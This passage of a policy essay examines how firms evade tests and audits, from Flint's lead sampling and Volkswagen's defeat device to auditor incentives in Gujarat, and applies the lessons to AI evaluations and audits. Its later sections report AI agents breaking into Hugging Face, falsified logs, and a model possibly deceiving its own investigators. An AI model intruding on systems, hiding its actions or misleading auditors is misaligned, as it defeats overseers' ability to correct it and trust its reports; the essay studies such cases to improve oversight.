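EPA officials told Mu and colleagues that local staff might be taking monitors offline innocently, for maintenance to prepare for the bad air. The researchers replied that, if so, the maintenance was making the monitors miss the peaks they were meant to record. An inspector can test the explanation by comparing maintenance logs with pollution forecasts.

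### Using a test that misses the problem

A laboratory can follow every step of a test correctly and still miss a danger if the test is not sensitive enough. Flint's instructions told residents to run the tap for at least five minutes, then leave the water standing for at least six hours before sampling. Running the tap rinses away water that has been sitting in lead pipes. When New York City retested a third of its schools without flushing the taps, nine times as many outlets exceeded the lead limit as before.

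A longer dispute concerns talc, a mineral used in body powder and make-up. Asbestos, which causes cancer, can form in the same rock. In 1976 the American cosmetics industry's trade association introduced a voluntary two-step test for asbestos called J4-1. The laboratory first examines the talc with X-rays, and looks at it under a light microscope only if the X-rays detect something. The FDA considers the method less sensitive and less specific than electron microscopy, and notes that its weaknesses have long been known.

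Researchers in the 1970s put the X-ray method's detection limit for one common type of asbestos at 0.25% by weight. A milligram of talc at that limit could contain about a billion fibres. The order of the steps matters too. If the X-rays miss nine out of ten contaminated samples, the two steps together will miss at least that many, however good the microscope is.

Defenders of the older tests have a case. The US Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for medicines, states in *Theory and Practice of Asbestos Detection in Pharmaceutical Talc* that X-rays and light microscopy "can be effective". An electron microscope also finds tiny mineral splinters that resemble asbestos fibres, and experts disagree about which of them are dangerous. According to HBW Insight's *FDA-Proposed Talc Testing Methods Likely Would Find Particles Of Concern; Then What?*, more sensitive testing would help researchers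 study the health effects of trace amounts, but could damage talc suppliers in the meantime. These are good reasons not to ban a product because of a single particle, but weaker reasons to use a test that cannot detect the particles at all.

Lawsuits by people with cancer revealed much of what the public knows about talc testing. In December 2018 Reuters reported, partly from documents disclosed in court, that some tests between 1971 and the early 2000s had found small amounts of asbestos in Johnson & Johnson's talc, and that the company had not told regulators. Johnson & Johnson called the report false and said thousands of tests had shown that its baby powder was free of asbestos. The number of tests is weak evidence without knowing how much asbestos each test could have missed.

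Regulators have not settled how to test talc for asbestos. In 2010 the FDA asked the Pharmacopeia to consider revising its tests, and in 2014 the Pharmacopeia's expert panel recommended electron microscopy. Specialists from eight federal agencies also favoured using both light and electron microscopes. In December 2024 the FDA proposed requiring standard test methods for cosmetics containing talc, but it withdrew the proposal in November 2025. The agency cited technical issues that commenters had raised and the complexity of asbestos testing, according to *FDA Yanks Proposal Requiring Talc-Containing Cosmetics To Test For Asbestos* (Frazin, 2025).

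An inspector should be wary of any result that reads "none detected" without giving the smallest amount the test could detect. The inspector can check a laboratory by sending it a sample with a known amount of contamination, labelled like all the others.

### Behaving differently under test

Volkswagen cheated on an official emissions test that worked properly. It sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that could recognise the test from clues such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the car was running at speed. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during a test and cut them back on the road, where the American cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

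Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by putting portable measuring equipment in the back of three diesel cars and driving them. The nonprofit that commissioned the work had expected to show that American diesels were clean. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. After the results came out in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found they still polluted too much. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, when American regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 models.

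Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. It admitted that employees had used the supposed repair to make the cars better at recognising a test. The researchers had found the problem without inside information, just by measuring the same car in the laboratory and in ordinary use and noticing that the results did not match. The European Union has since added road tests to its approval process.

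### Not writing it down

General Motors paid a fine in a settlement for reporting its ignition-switch defect late. The settlement also revealed a 2008 training presentation that listed nearly 70 words and phrases for employees to avoid in their writing. The list included lurid terms such as "Kevorkianesque", "rolling sarcophagus" and "Hindenburg", but also ordinary words that an engineer would need to describe a fault, including "defect", "safety", "problem" and "failed". The suggested replacements included "issue" or "condition" for "problem", and "does not perform to design" for a defective part.

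GM had a plausible reason to discourage exaggeration, since a lawyer suing the company could read an engineer's joke about a "death trap" to a jury even if the joke proved nothing about the car. But this does not explain why the list of discouraged words included "defect", the legal term for what a carmaker must report. If an engineer avoids the word, a search for it will miss the file, and a manager who reads the file can more easily believe that the duty to report has not begun.

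GM hired an outside lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate. Some employees told his team that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. A belief like this can spread without a written instruction, so an inspector may never find an order to stop taking notes. It is easier to find the gaps in the record, by comparing the words in customers' complaints with those in the engineers' reports on the same complaints, and by looking for important meetings that appear in calendars but have no minutes.

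### Routing it through lawyers

Legal privilege can encourage an honest audit, but it also lets a firm investigate an incident and keep the findings private. In the United States, it can cover a technical consultant's work if a lawyer hired the consultant to help give legal advice. A related rule protects documents prepared because of an expected lawsuit. Many companies therefore call a lawyer first when hackers break in, and the lawyer hires the investigators. The cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

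*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on over sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others. It reports that lawyers increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report. Lawyers also often limit who inside the company may learn the conclusions, refuse to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing, and tell investigators not to recommend improvements. Some prefer investigators who do not know the company's systems well, because a court may treat work by its usual security firm as ordinary business, which privilege does not cover.

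The caution extends to wording and to work done before any break-in. According to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, lawyers told researchers they tried to prevent risk assessments that drew attention to glaring weaknesses, for example with red markings. This resembles GM's list of words, except that here lawyers had also made the engineers' findings harder to obtain.

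Interviews can show that a practice exists and why people follow it, but not how common it is. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) reports similar pressures from 69 interviews, but the two research teams overlap, so it does not independently confirm the first paper. Written advice from lawyers supports both papers. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* cites a law firm's suggestion that companies consider having no investigative report prepared.

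Courts have rejected some claims of privilege, with mixed results. After a thief stole data on about 100 million people from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank argued that its investigators' report was privileged. A judge ordered the bank to hand it over in 2020, partly because the bank already had a contract with the investigators for this kind of work and would have wanted a report anyway. In *Privilege Under Pressure*, the blogger Dissent (2025) passes on two lawyers' summary of this and later cases, and their advice to assume that privilege will not cover communications with investigators. A company that follows this advice may write less instead of disclosing more, and if it avoids producing a report at all, courts will have none to order released.

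Schwarcz and colleagues propose to protect the investigation, whether or not a lawyer runs it, and to require companies to disclose specified technical evidence and analysis. An authority would then get the facts even if the company never wrote a report. Until a law requires this, an inspector can look for an investigator's invoice with no matching report, or ask who is doing the repairs and what instructions they are following.

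### Why intent may not matter

Volkswagen is the only organisation in these cases that admitted it meant to deceive a regulator about a test. GM and the breach lawyers acted deliberately, but their aim may have been to limit lawsuits. Advising a client to write less is also usually lawful. Nobody has identified the people behind the pollution patterns. In the talc dispute, companies relied on a method that the industry and the Pharmacopeia both recognised, even though its weaknesses were known.

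Flint shows how hard it can be to tell whether a search was designed to find nothing. According to a prosecutor quoted in *Former Flint official gets plea deal in water crisis probe* (Carmody, 2016), a city official admitted manipulating the report and said that two state officials had told him by telephone to do so. Both state officials later pleaded no contest to lesser charges about other matters (Michigan Public, *Here's the latest on the officials facing charges*, 2019). But Michigan's auditor general thought it appropriate to exclude the two samples and found no intentional disregard of the rules (Michigan Public, *Independent report confirms state made mistakes, but not "intentional" ones*, 2015). A later audit found that in other cities, too, the state did not verify whether lead samples came from the right homes (Michigan Public, 2016). That points to carelessness, or at least to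 habits that existed before anyone had a reason to hide Flint's lead. The last prosecutions collapsed in 2023 without a trial.

In July 2015, Flint's residents were drinking lead, and the right response was to count the samples and treat the water, whether the deletions were a plot or a mistake. State Senator Jim Ananich said that whether the errors were purposeful "isn't as important to me as the glaring systematic problems". A regulator can likewise write rules that don't require proof of intent. If a rule forbids anyone to drop a sample after seeing the result, an inspector needs only the dates on two documents to show a violation.

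A regulator can also remove the benefit of an evasion without accusing anyone. Mu and colleagues suggest filling in a monitor's missing days with readings from nearby monitors, weighted by distance. An operator would then gain little by turning the monitor off on a bad day, and would lose little if it really broke. The method only works where there are other monitors nearby, and it could fill in just 39% of the missing readings for fine particles. For the rest, a regulator would have to allow fewer missed days or require a replacement monitor.

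Intent still matters for punishment, but that question can wait until the search has been repeated properly. Nobody should go to prison because a water tester made an honest mistake about a filter, and a firm that reports its own sampling error deserves better treatment than one that hid it.

### Weak tests of AI models

AI developers usually design their own tests, run them and interpret the results, so they can choose how hard to look, which version of a model to examine and what result counts as dangerous. Critics have documented problems with all three choices since 2025. The developers have offered explanations, and none of the cases proves that a company meant to conceal a danger.

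A search can miss an ability because the testers put in too little effort. A model may show the ability only with the right tools, enough attempts or extra training. If it solves a hacking task on one attempt in ten, a tester who allows one attempt has a 10% chance of seeing a success, while a tester who allows ten has a 65% chance of seeing at least one. In 2024 Meta published a hacking test on which the best model scored 0.05 out of 1 for one kind of attack. Because the test was public, Google researchers could run it themselves. They gave models tools such as a debugger, along with room to try different approaches, and reached a score of 1.

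In April 2025 the Financial Times raised a similar concern about OpenAI. The company had promised to test its models after training them further for dangerous tasks, as a determined misuser might. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had done so only in a limited way, on an older model, and had not reported such results for newer ones such as o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed procedure for this kind of test and that it was confident in its methods. It revised its Preparedness Framework the same month, and Steven Adler, a former employee, pointed out that the new version had dropped the general requirement to test specially trained models. In August, however, OpenAI trained its gpt-oss model for biology and hacking before releasing it for public download, and reported that the model still stayed below its threshold for high risk.

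An inspector can ask how many attempts and which tools the developer gave the model, and how much the developer spent on the test compared with what a customer could spend. If outsiders get a much higher score within weeks of release, the developer probably put too little effort into the test.

The Financial Times reported that companies often ran safety tests on earlier versions of a model, known as checkpoints, instead of the version they released. OpenAI said its checkpoints were "basically identical" to the final models. That may be true, but an outsider cannot confirm it without access to both.

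A ranking of AI models that same month showed how different two versions of a model can be. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, adapted for conversation, in LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. It came second. Users noticed that the downloadable version behaved differently, and when LMArena added that one, it came in around 32nd. Meta said that it experimented with many custom versions and had labelled this one as experimental. LMArena responded that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its rules. Nobody's safety depended on the ranking, but a developer could just as easily run a safety test on an unrepresentative version. This problem arose for safety tests in February 2026, when Google initially took the position that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro also covered the Deep Think update, which scored much higher.

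If the version number or another identifier in the test record does not match the product's, the developer may have tested a different version from the one it released. If the developer insists that the two versions are equivalent, an inspector can ask it to rerun a few of the tests on the released version.

A developer can keep a test the same but change what the result means. OpenAI's original framework tracked four risks, including persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or actions. The company could release a model only if each risk was rated "medium" or below after safeguards. In February 2025 OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 "medium" for persuasion, the highest rating that allowed release. In April it removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said it would address the risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products in political campaigns and investigating misuse.

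On 14 May 2025, Anthropic revised its policy so that the security standard for its more dangerous models no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as certain employees with access to systems that handle a model's weights. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and applied the standard for the first time. Critics spotted the revision in Anthropic's public change log. Anthropic described the standard as protection against groups such as criminal hackers and corporate spies, and left the most sophisticated attackers out of scope.

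Both changes may have been reasonable, since the first thresholds were partly guesses and companies should correct bad ones. But meeting a threshold written after the result is weak evidence of safety, just as success in a drug trial is weak evidence if the main outcome was chosen afterwards. An inspector can check for this by comparing the dates of the tests, the revision and the release. Dates are less help in OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the company relied on a reading of its existing wording rather than a revision. A threshold should therefore be precise enough that an outsider applying it to the same results would reach the same answer.

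### Signs and counter-rules

| Evasion | Sign | Counter-rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping or picking samples | Exclusions after the result, mostly in the firm's favour | Log samples when collected; report excluded ones too |
| Choosing the time | Gaps or clean readings on predictable days | Unannounced or continuous tests; fill gaps from other data |
| Insensitive method | "None detected" with no detection limit | State the limit; include blind samples with known contamination |
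| Behaving differently under test | Worse results in ordinary use | Independent tests in ordinary use |
| Not writing it down | Missing minutes; complaints and reports use different words | Require a factual record in a fixed form |
| Routing it through lawyers | An investigator's invoice but no report | Require the facts regardless of privilege |
| Little effort to bring out an AI ability | Outsiders soon get much higher scores | Set minimum attempts, tools and training |
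| Testing a different AI version | Identifiers do not match | Retest the released version |
| Moving the threshold | Revision dated between test and release | Apply the old threshold to models already tested |

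## Appointing auditors who will report what they find

Checking a firm's tests takes time and expertise that regulators often lack, so many laws require the firm to hire an outside auditor to do it. The firm usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee, negotiates what the audit will cover and decides whether to rehire the auditor.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of 2 a year from the pump maker and expects to keep it as a client for ten years. If the auditor reports that the firm's tests were a sham, it loses the client and 20 in profit. If it approves the tests, there is a 5% chance that somebody exposes the false report and the auditor loses 100. That is an expected loss of 5, so approving the tests is the better bet. The auditor may not even have to lie, since it can ask fewer questions.

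### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The formal safeguards were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But the factories chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, then around $480, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

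Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for some plants in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

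- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for proper measurements and a small profit;
- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more (52,500 rupees for the most accurate half, 35,000 for the least accurate quarter).

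Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system, where auditors did not expect it. For particles in chimney gases, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% that were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The repeat readings put 59% of the plants over the limit and only 19% in that narrow range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

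The reform cut false readings of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit if the plant was in the reformed system, so better auditors choosing to join does not fully explain the improvement. Some cheating continued, with auditors in the reformed system still placing 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

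About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants risked the most from an honest audit.

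The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false readings. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues thought the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

Every plant in the reformed group got all of the changes, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment, repeat readings or accuracy bonuses each contributed. The bonuses began a year after the other changes, and reported pollution in the reformed group then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This is some evidence that the bonuses had a separate effect, though something else could have changed at the same time.

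Duflo and colleagues argued that the parts depend on one another. Auditors who get a higher fee can still take bribes if nobody checks their readings. Even with checks, a reputation for leniency helps auditors win clients if plants still choose who audits them. In the pump example, if the firm can't choose its auditor, the auditor no longer loses 20 by reporting honestly, but a bribe of just over 5 would still buy a false report. If repeat tests raise the chance of exposure from 5% to 20%, the bribe has to exceed 20.

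The plants also had reason to expect the regulator to act on bad news. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. If the regulator had been known to ignore audits, making them more honest would probably have reduced pollution less.

### Which factory auditors record more violations

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international companies. The auditors looked for problems such as child labour, unpaid overtime and unsafe buildings. They recorded fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. They also recorded fewer when someone on the audit team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

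Nobody repeated these inspections, so the study cannot establish which auditors were right. Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run, and factories that an auditor has visited before may have fixed the problems that auditor found. But the result on payment is consistent with the Gujarat experiment, and the result on repeat visits suggests that a regulator should rotate individual auditors as well as audit firms. In Gujarat, a three-year limit on audit firms had not prevented widespread false reporting.

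American companies still choose and pay their auditors, and regulation relies more on policing auditors than on changing who hires them. As Duflo and colleagues note, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a body that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the securities regulator also argued for requiring companies to rotate auditors, but Congress did not adopt the proposal.

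### Inspectors on Boeing's payroll

The FAA lets some employees of aircraft makers approve designs on its behalf. It doesn't have the staff to examine every part of an airliner, and the maker's engineers usually know the aircraft best. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually. Under an arrangement that began at Boeing in 2009, the company chose them itself, and they answered to its managers.

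The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 after delegating most of the detailed work to Boeing. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but in 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification staff had not known about the change. FAA officials who decided on pilot training agreed to leave MCAS out of the manuals while they still believed it was the original version. To settle a criminal charge in 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

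In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. A US House committee investigation found that at least four of the employees acting for the FAA had learned of the test, but found no evidence that anyone at Boeing told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. MCAS acted on a faulty reading from a single sensor in both of the crashes that followed, which killed 346 people.

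Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee a company selects for this work and give them advisers from its own staff. The law forbids managers from interfering with these employees. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command. The FAA must also review critical new design features itself before it delegates work on them. But the company still pays the employees. In 2024 an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing's reforms had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, particularly in decisions about salaries and layoffs.

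### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois's AI law requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment must not depend on the result. The auditor must show that it is competent and has experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on site.

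The auditor's report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, any material departures, and the developer's internal controls. It must also explain the auditor's methods and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations.

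The Act's most important weakness is that it lets the developer pick the auditor. The state does not license auditors, repeat any of their work or limit how many years they may keep the same client. The Act bars payment that depends on the result of an audit, but an auditor can still lose next year's contract over this year's findings. On these points Illinois will have fewer safeguards than Gujarat had before the experiment. The Act also refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are well established for company accounts but not for the safety of frontier models.

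The audit is also a weak check on incident reporting. It covers the part of the Act on a developer's safety framework and public statements, but the duty to report critical safety incidents is in a separate part. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents, so an auditor could look into them when reviewing the framework, but nothing requires the auditor to check whether every reportable incident was reported to the state. Yet Illinois will accept a federal reporting law in place of its own only if the federal law requires independent audits of incident reporting.

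### The terms of the OpenAI investigation

No audit duty applied in the summer of 2026, so the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in needed OpenAI's agreement to its terms. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe those terms in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

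OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation would cover. On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, why they did it and whether they hid it. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the other one, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out three subjects from METR's proposal:

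- whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how training had produced the behaviour.

It excluded OpenAI's response, the company's safeguards, and the extent of the security breach. California has since included the wider pattern in its lawsuit.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices reviewing about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they used their drafts to point out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, extending their time there to six days, and increased the number of records to about 1,300. They estimated that these records covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board during the main week. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main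 model involved.

The auditors took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. They needed AI to get through so much material, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They reported that the model made errors and that they could not rule out deliberate deception in its analysis.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, except an outline of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, while the investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the text.

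The most useful evidence about independence is in a footnote, where Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents in future, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. This shows that even an unpaid investigator can depend on the firm, because the firm decides whether to let anyone in next time. The Gujarat auditors had a similar reason to keep clients happy, but they falsified readings instead of disclosing the pressure.

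### Whether limited access is better than none

Critics object that a company can use a friendly reviewer to make itself look supervised. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators such as METR access like that of employees. SE Gyges (2026) then argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and not independent, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges pointed out that accountants with comparable personal ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

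Anthropic's stated criteria address only part of this. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially or operationally. It also names the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. Having several reduces the influence of any one friendly reviewer, but Anthropic still chooses them all.

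Even so, outsiders would have known less without invited reviewers. Wijk and colleagues called their investigation a strong precedent, and it revealed evidence about falsified logs that no American authority had published. Preparing for outsiders can also make a company search its own records more carefully. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's July search for break-ins by its models missed a set of test records. Anthropic noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, and they revealed a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but might not have found it then without METR's review.

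This reply justifies inviting outside reviewers where the law requires no review, but it is a poor reason to make invited reviews the legal standard, because the company can withdraw the invitation when it has most to hide.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

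The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is only one case, but it is direct evidence that a public summary can mislead even an expert reader.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but allowed its publication even though it was critical of the company. Jurkovic and colleagues said that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Still, a veto makes any collection of published reviews hard to interpret, because readers may never hear about the ones a company blocked.

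The terms were better for a review published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data as well as the private report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could say that it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A regulator could require this kind of statement about redactions in every audit with little added burden.

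### Adapting the Gujarat reforms to AI

| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois from 2028 | OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | Researchers, at random | The developer | Agreed with OpenAI |
| Who pays | A central pool | The developer | No fee; OpenAI gave credits |
| Who sets the scope | The regulator's rules | The Act | OpenAI set the dates; both agreed the questions |
| Who repeats the work | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody has to | Nobody |
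| Who can redact the report | Not part of the system | The developer, on listed grounds | OpenAI |

Illinois already has a way to fund a central pool. The Act makes large developers share its administrative costs, and the legislature could add auditors' fees to those costs. The state's emergency management agency could then pay the auditors and assign them from an approved list.

Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms. Only a few organisations have the skills to audit a frontier developer, and many of their staff know people at the companies. If there were only three qualified auditors, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting the same one again, so the state would need to forbid consecutive appointments. Developers could also reasonably object to an auditor that works for a competitor or has poor security. The state could let them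 reject one auditor for a stated reason without letting them choose the replacement.

Repeat checks would also have to work differently, because with perhaps five audits a year, repeating one in full would leave the other four unchecked. A second team could instead repeat a random fifth of the tests in every audit. If an auditor had misreported ten of 100 results, a team repeating 20 of the tests would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of those ten. AI models can give different results on the same test, so the second team would need to run each test enough times to tell a false report from ordinary variation. It would also need access to the same sensitive material as the first team, which increases the risk of a leak.

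## Protecting reports that bypass the firm

An auditor may visit a firm once a year and mainly sees what is in its records. Employees, customers and outside researchers can notice a problem at any time, and the firm has less control over whom they tell.

In the pump example, hiding a known defect cost 10 on average because outsiders had a 0.1 chance of discovering it. Suppose an engineer who knows about the defect also has a 0.2 chance of telling a regulator. The chance that hiding fails rises to 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28, so hiding costs 28 on average, while a repair still costs 10.

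But the engineer cannot report a defect that nobody at the firm has found. The threat of a report raises the cost of searching and then hiding the result from 3 to 6.6, while not looking still costs 2. Suppose instead that there is no such engineer, but a hospital tests its own pumps and has a separate 0.1 chance of finding the defect. Not looking then costs the firm 3.8, more than the 3 it would pay to search and repair. Outsiders who do their own checking therefore deter strategic ignorance as well as concealment. Whistleblowers deter concealment, but they can help against ignorance mainly where the law requires a search, by reporting that the firm skipped it.

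### Who exposed corporate frauds

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, more than any other group, according to *University of Chicago Researcher Finds Whistleblowers Are Best Detectors of Fraud* (Whistleblower Network News, 2010). Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, and the SEC 6.6%. An earlier version of the paper found that people with an explicit duty to detect fraud discovered 35% of cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and slightly more than half afterwards.

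The study covers only frauds that came out, so it cannot show what share of all frauds employees reveal. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed. The paper concluded that employees, except those who could claim a reward, "seem to lose from whistle blowing" (quoted in Business Ethics, *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?*, 2010).

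That exception comes from the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government and keep part of the money recovered. Health companies are especially vulnerable to these suits because the government pays for so much of what they sell. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those elsewhere. The comparison rests on small numbers, since employees exposed at most 37 of the 216 frauds, and health care may differ in other ways. But the gap is large, and it is in the direction we would expect if rewards encourage employees to report fraud.

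### What the SEC pays for

The SEC has run a reward programme for tips about securities violations since 2011. It pays 10% to 30% of the money collected if original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal year 2025 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026), down from more than $255 million to 47 people the year before (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024).

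The average award therefore fell from about $5.4 million to $1.3 million. *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* (Whistleblower Network News) reports that the SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. By August, total payments for the year were slightly ahead of 2025, but *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) found that the average had fallen to a record low. Both articles come from an outlet that campaigns for whistleblowers. A few very large cases can also change these totals greatly, so one lean year does not prove that the SEC has become less generous.

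Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research in which Heemin Lee tested whether the programme deters fraud. Lee compared companies for which whistle-blower rewards were new with companies already exposed to reward-seeking lawsuits under state laws, for which the federal programme changed less. The published version, written with Philip Berger, estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of accounting fraud at the newly exposed companies by 12% to 22%. Part of the fall could reflect better concealment, because researchers cannot observe fraud that stays hidden. The estimate is still more useful to a regulator than a count of tips, because it concerns what companies did.

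Rewards of this kind would do little under current AI laws. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a single fine would not pass the SEC's threshold, and a 30% share of it would be $300,000. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). A legislature that wanted to pay informants at AI companies would need larger fines or a separate fund.

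### The Firestone tyres

Customers and insurers can see failures that happen far from the factory. In July 1998 Sam Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, told the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, about 21 cases in which the tread had peeled off Firestone tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers. NHTSA did not open an investigation, even after Boyden sent more cases the following year.

In February 2000 KHOU, a Houston television station, broadcast a report on fatal crashes involving Firestone tyres. Drivers with similar stories began calling the station and NHTSA, which opened an investigation in May. In August Firestone recalled about 6.5 million tyres still in use. NHTSA eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths in the United States. Ford had been replacing Firestone tyres in Saudi Arabia and other countries since 1999, but American law did not then require it to report a foreign recall.

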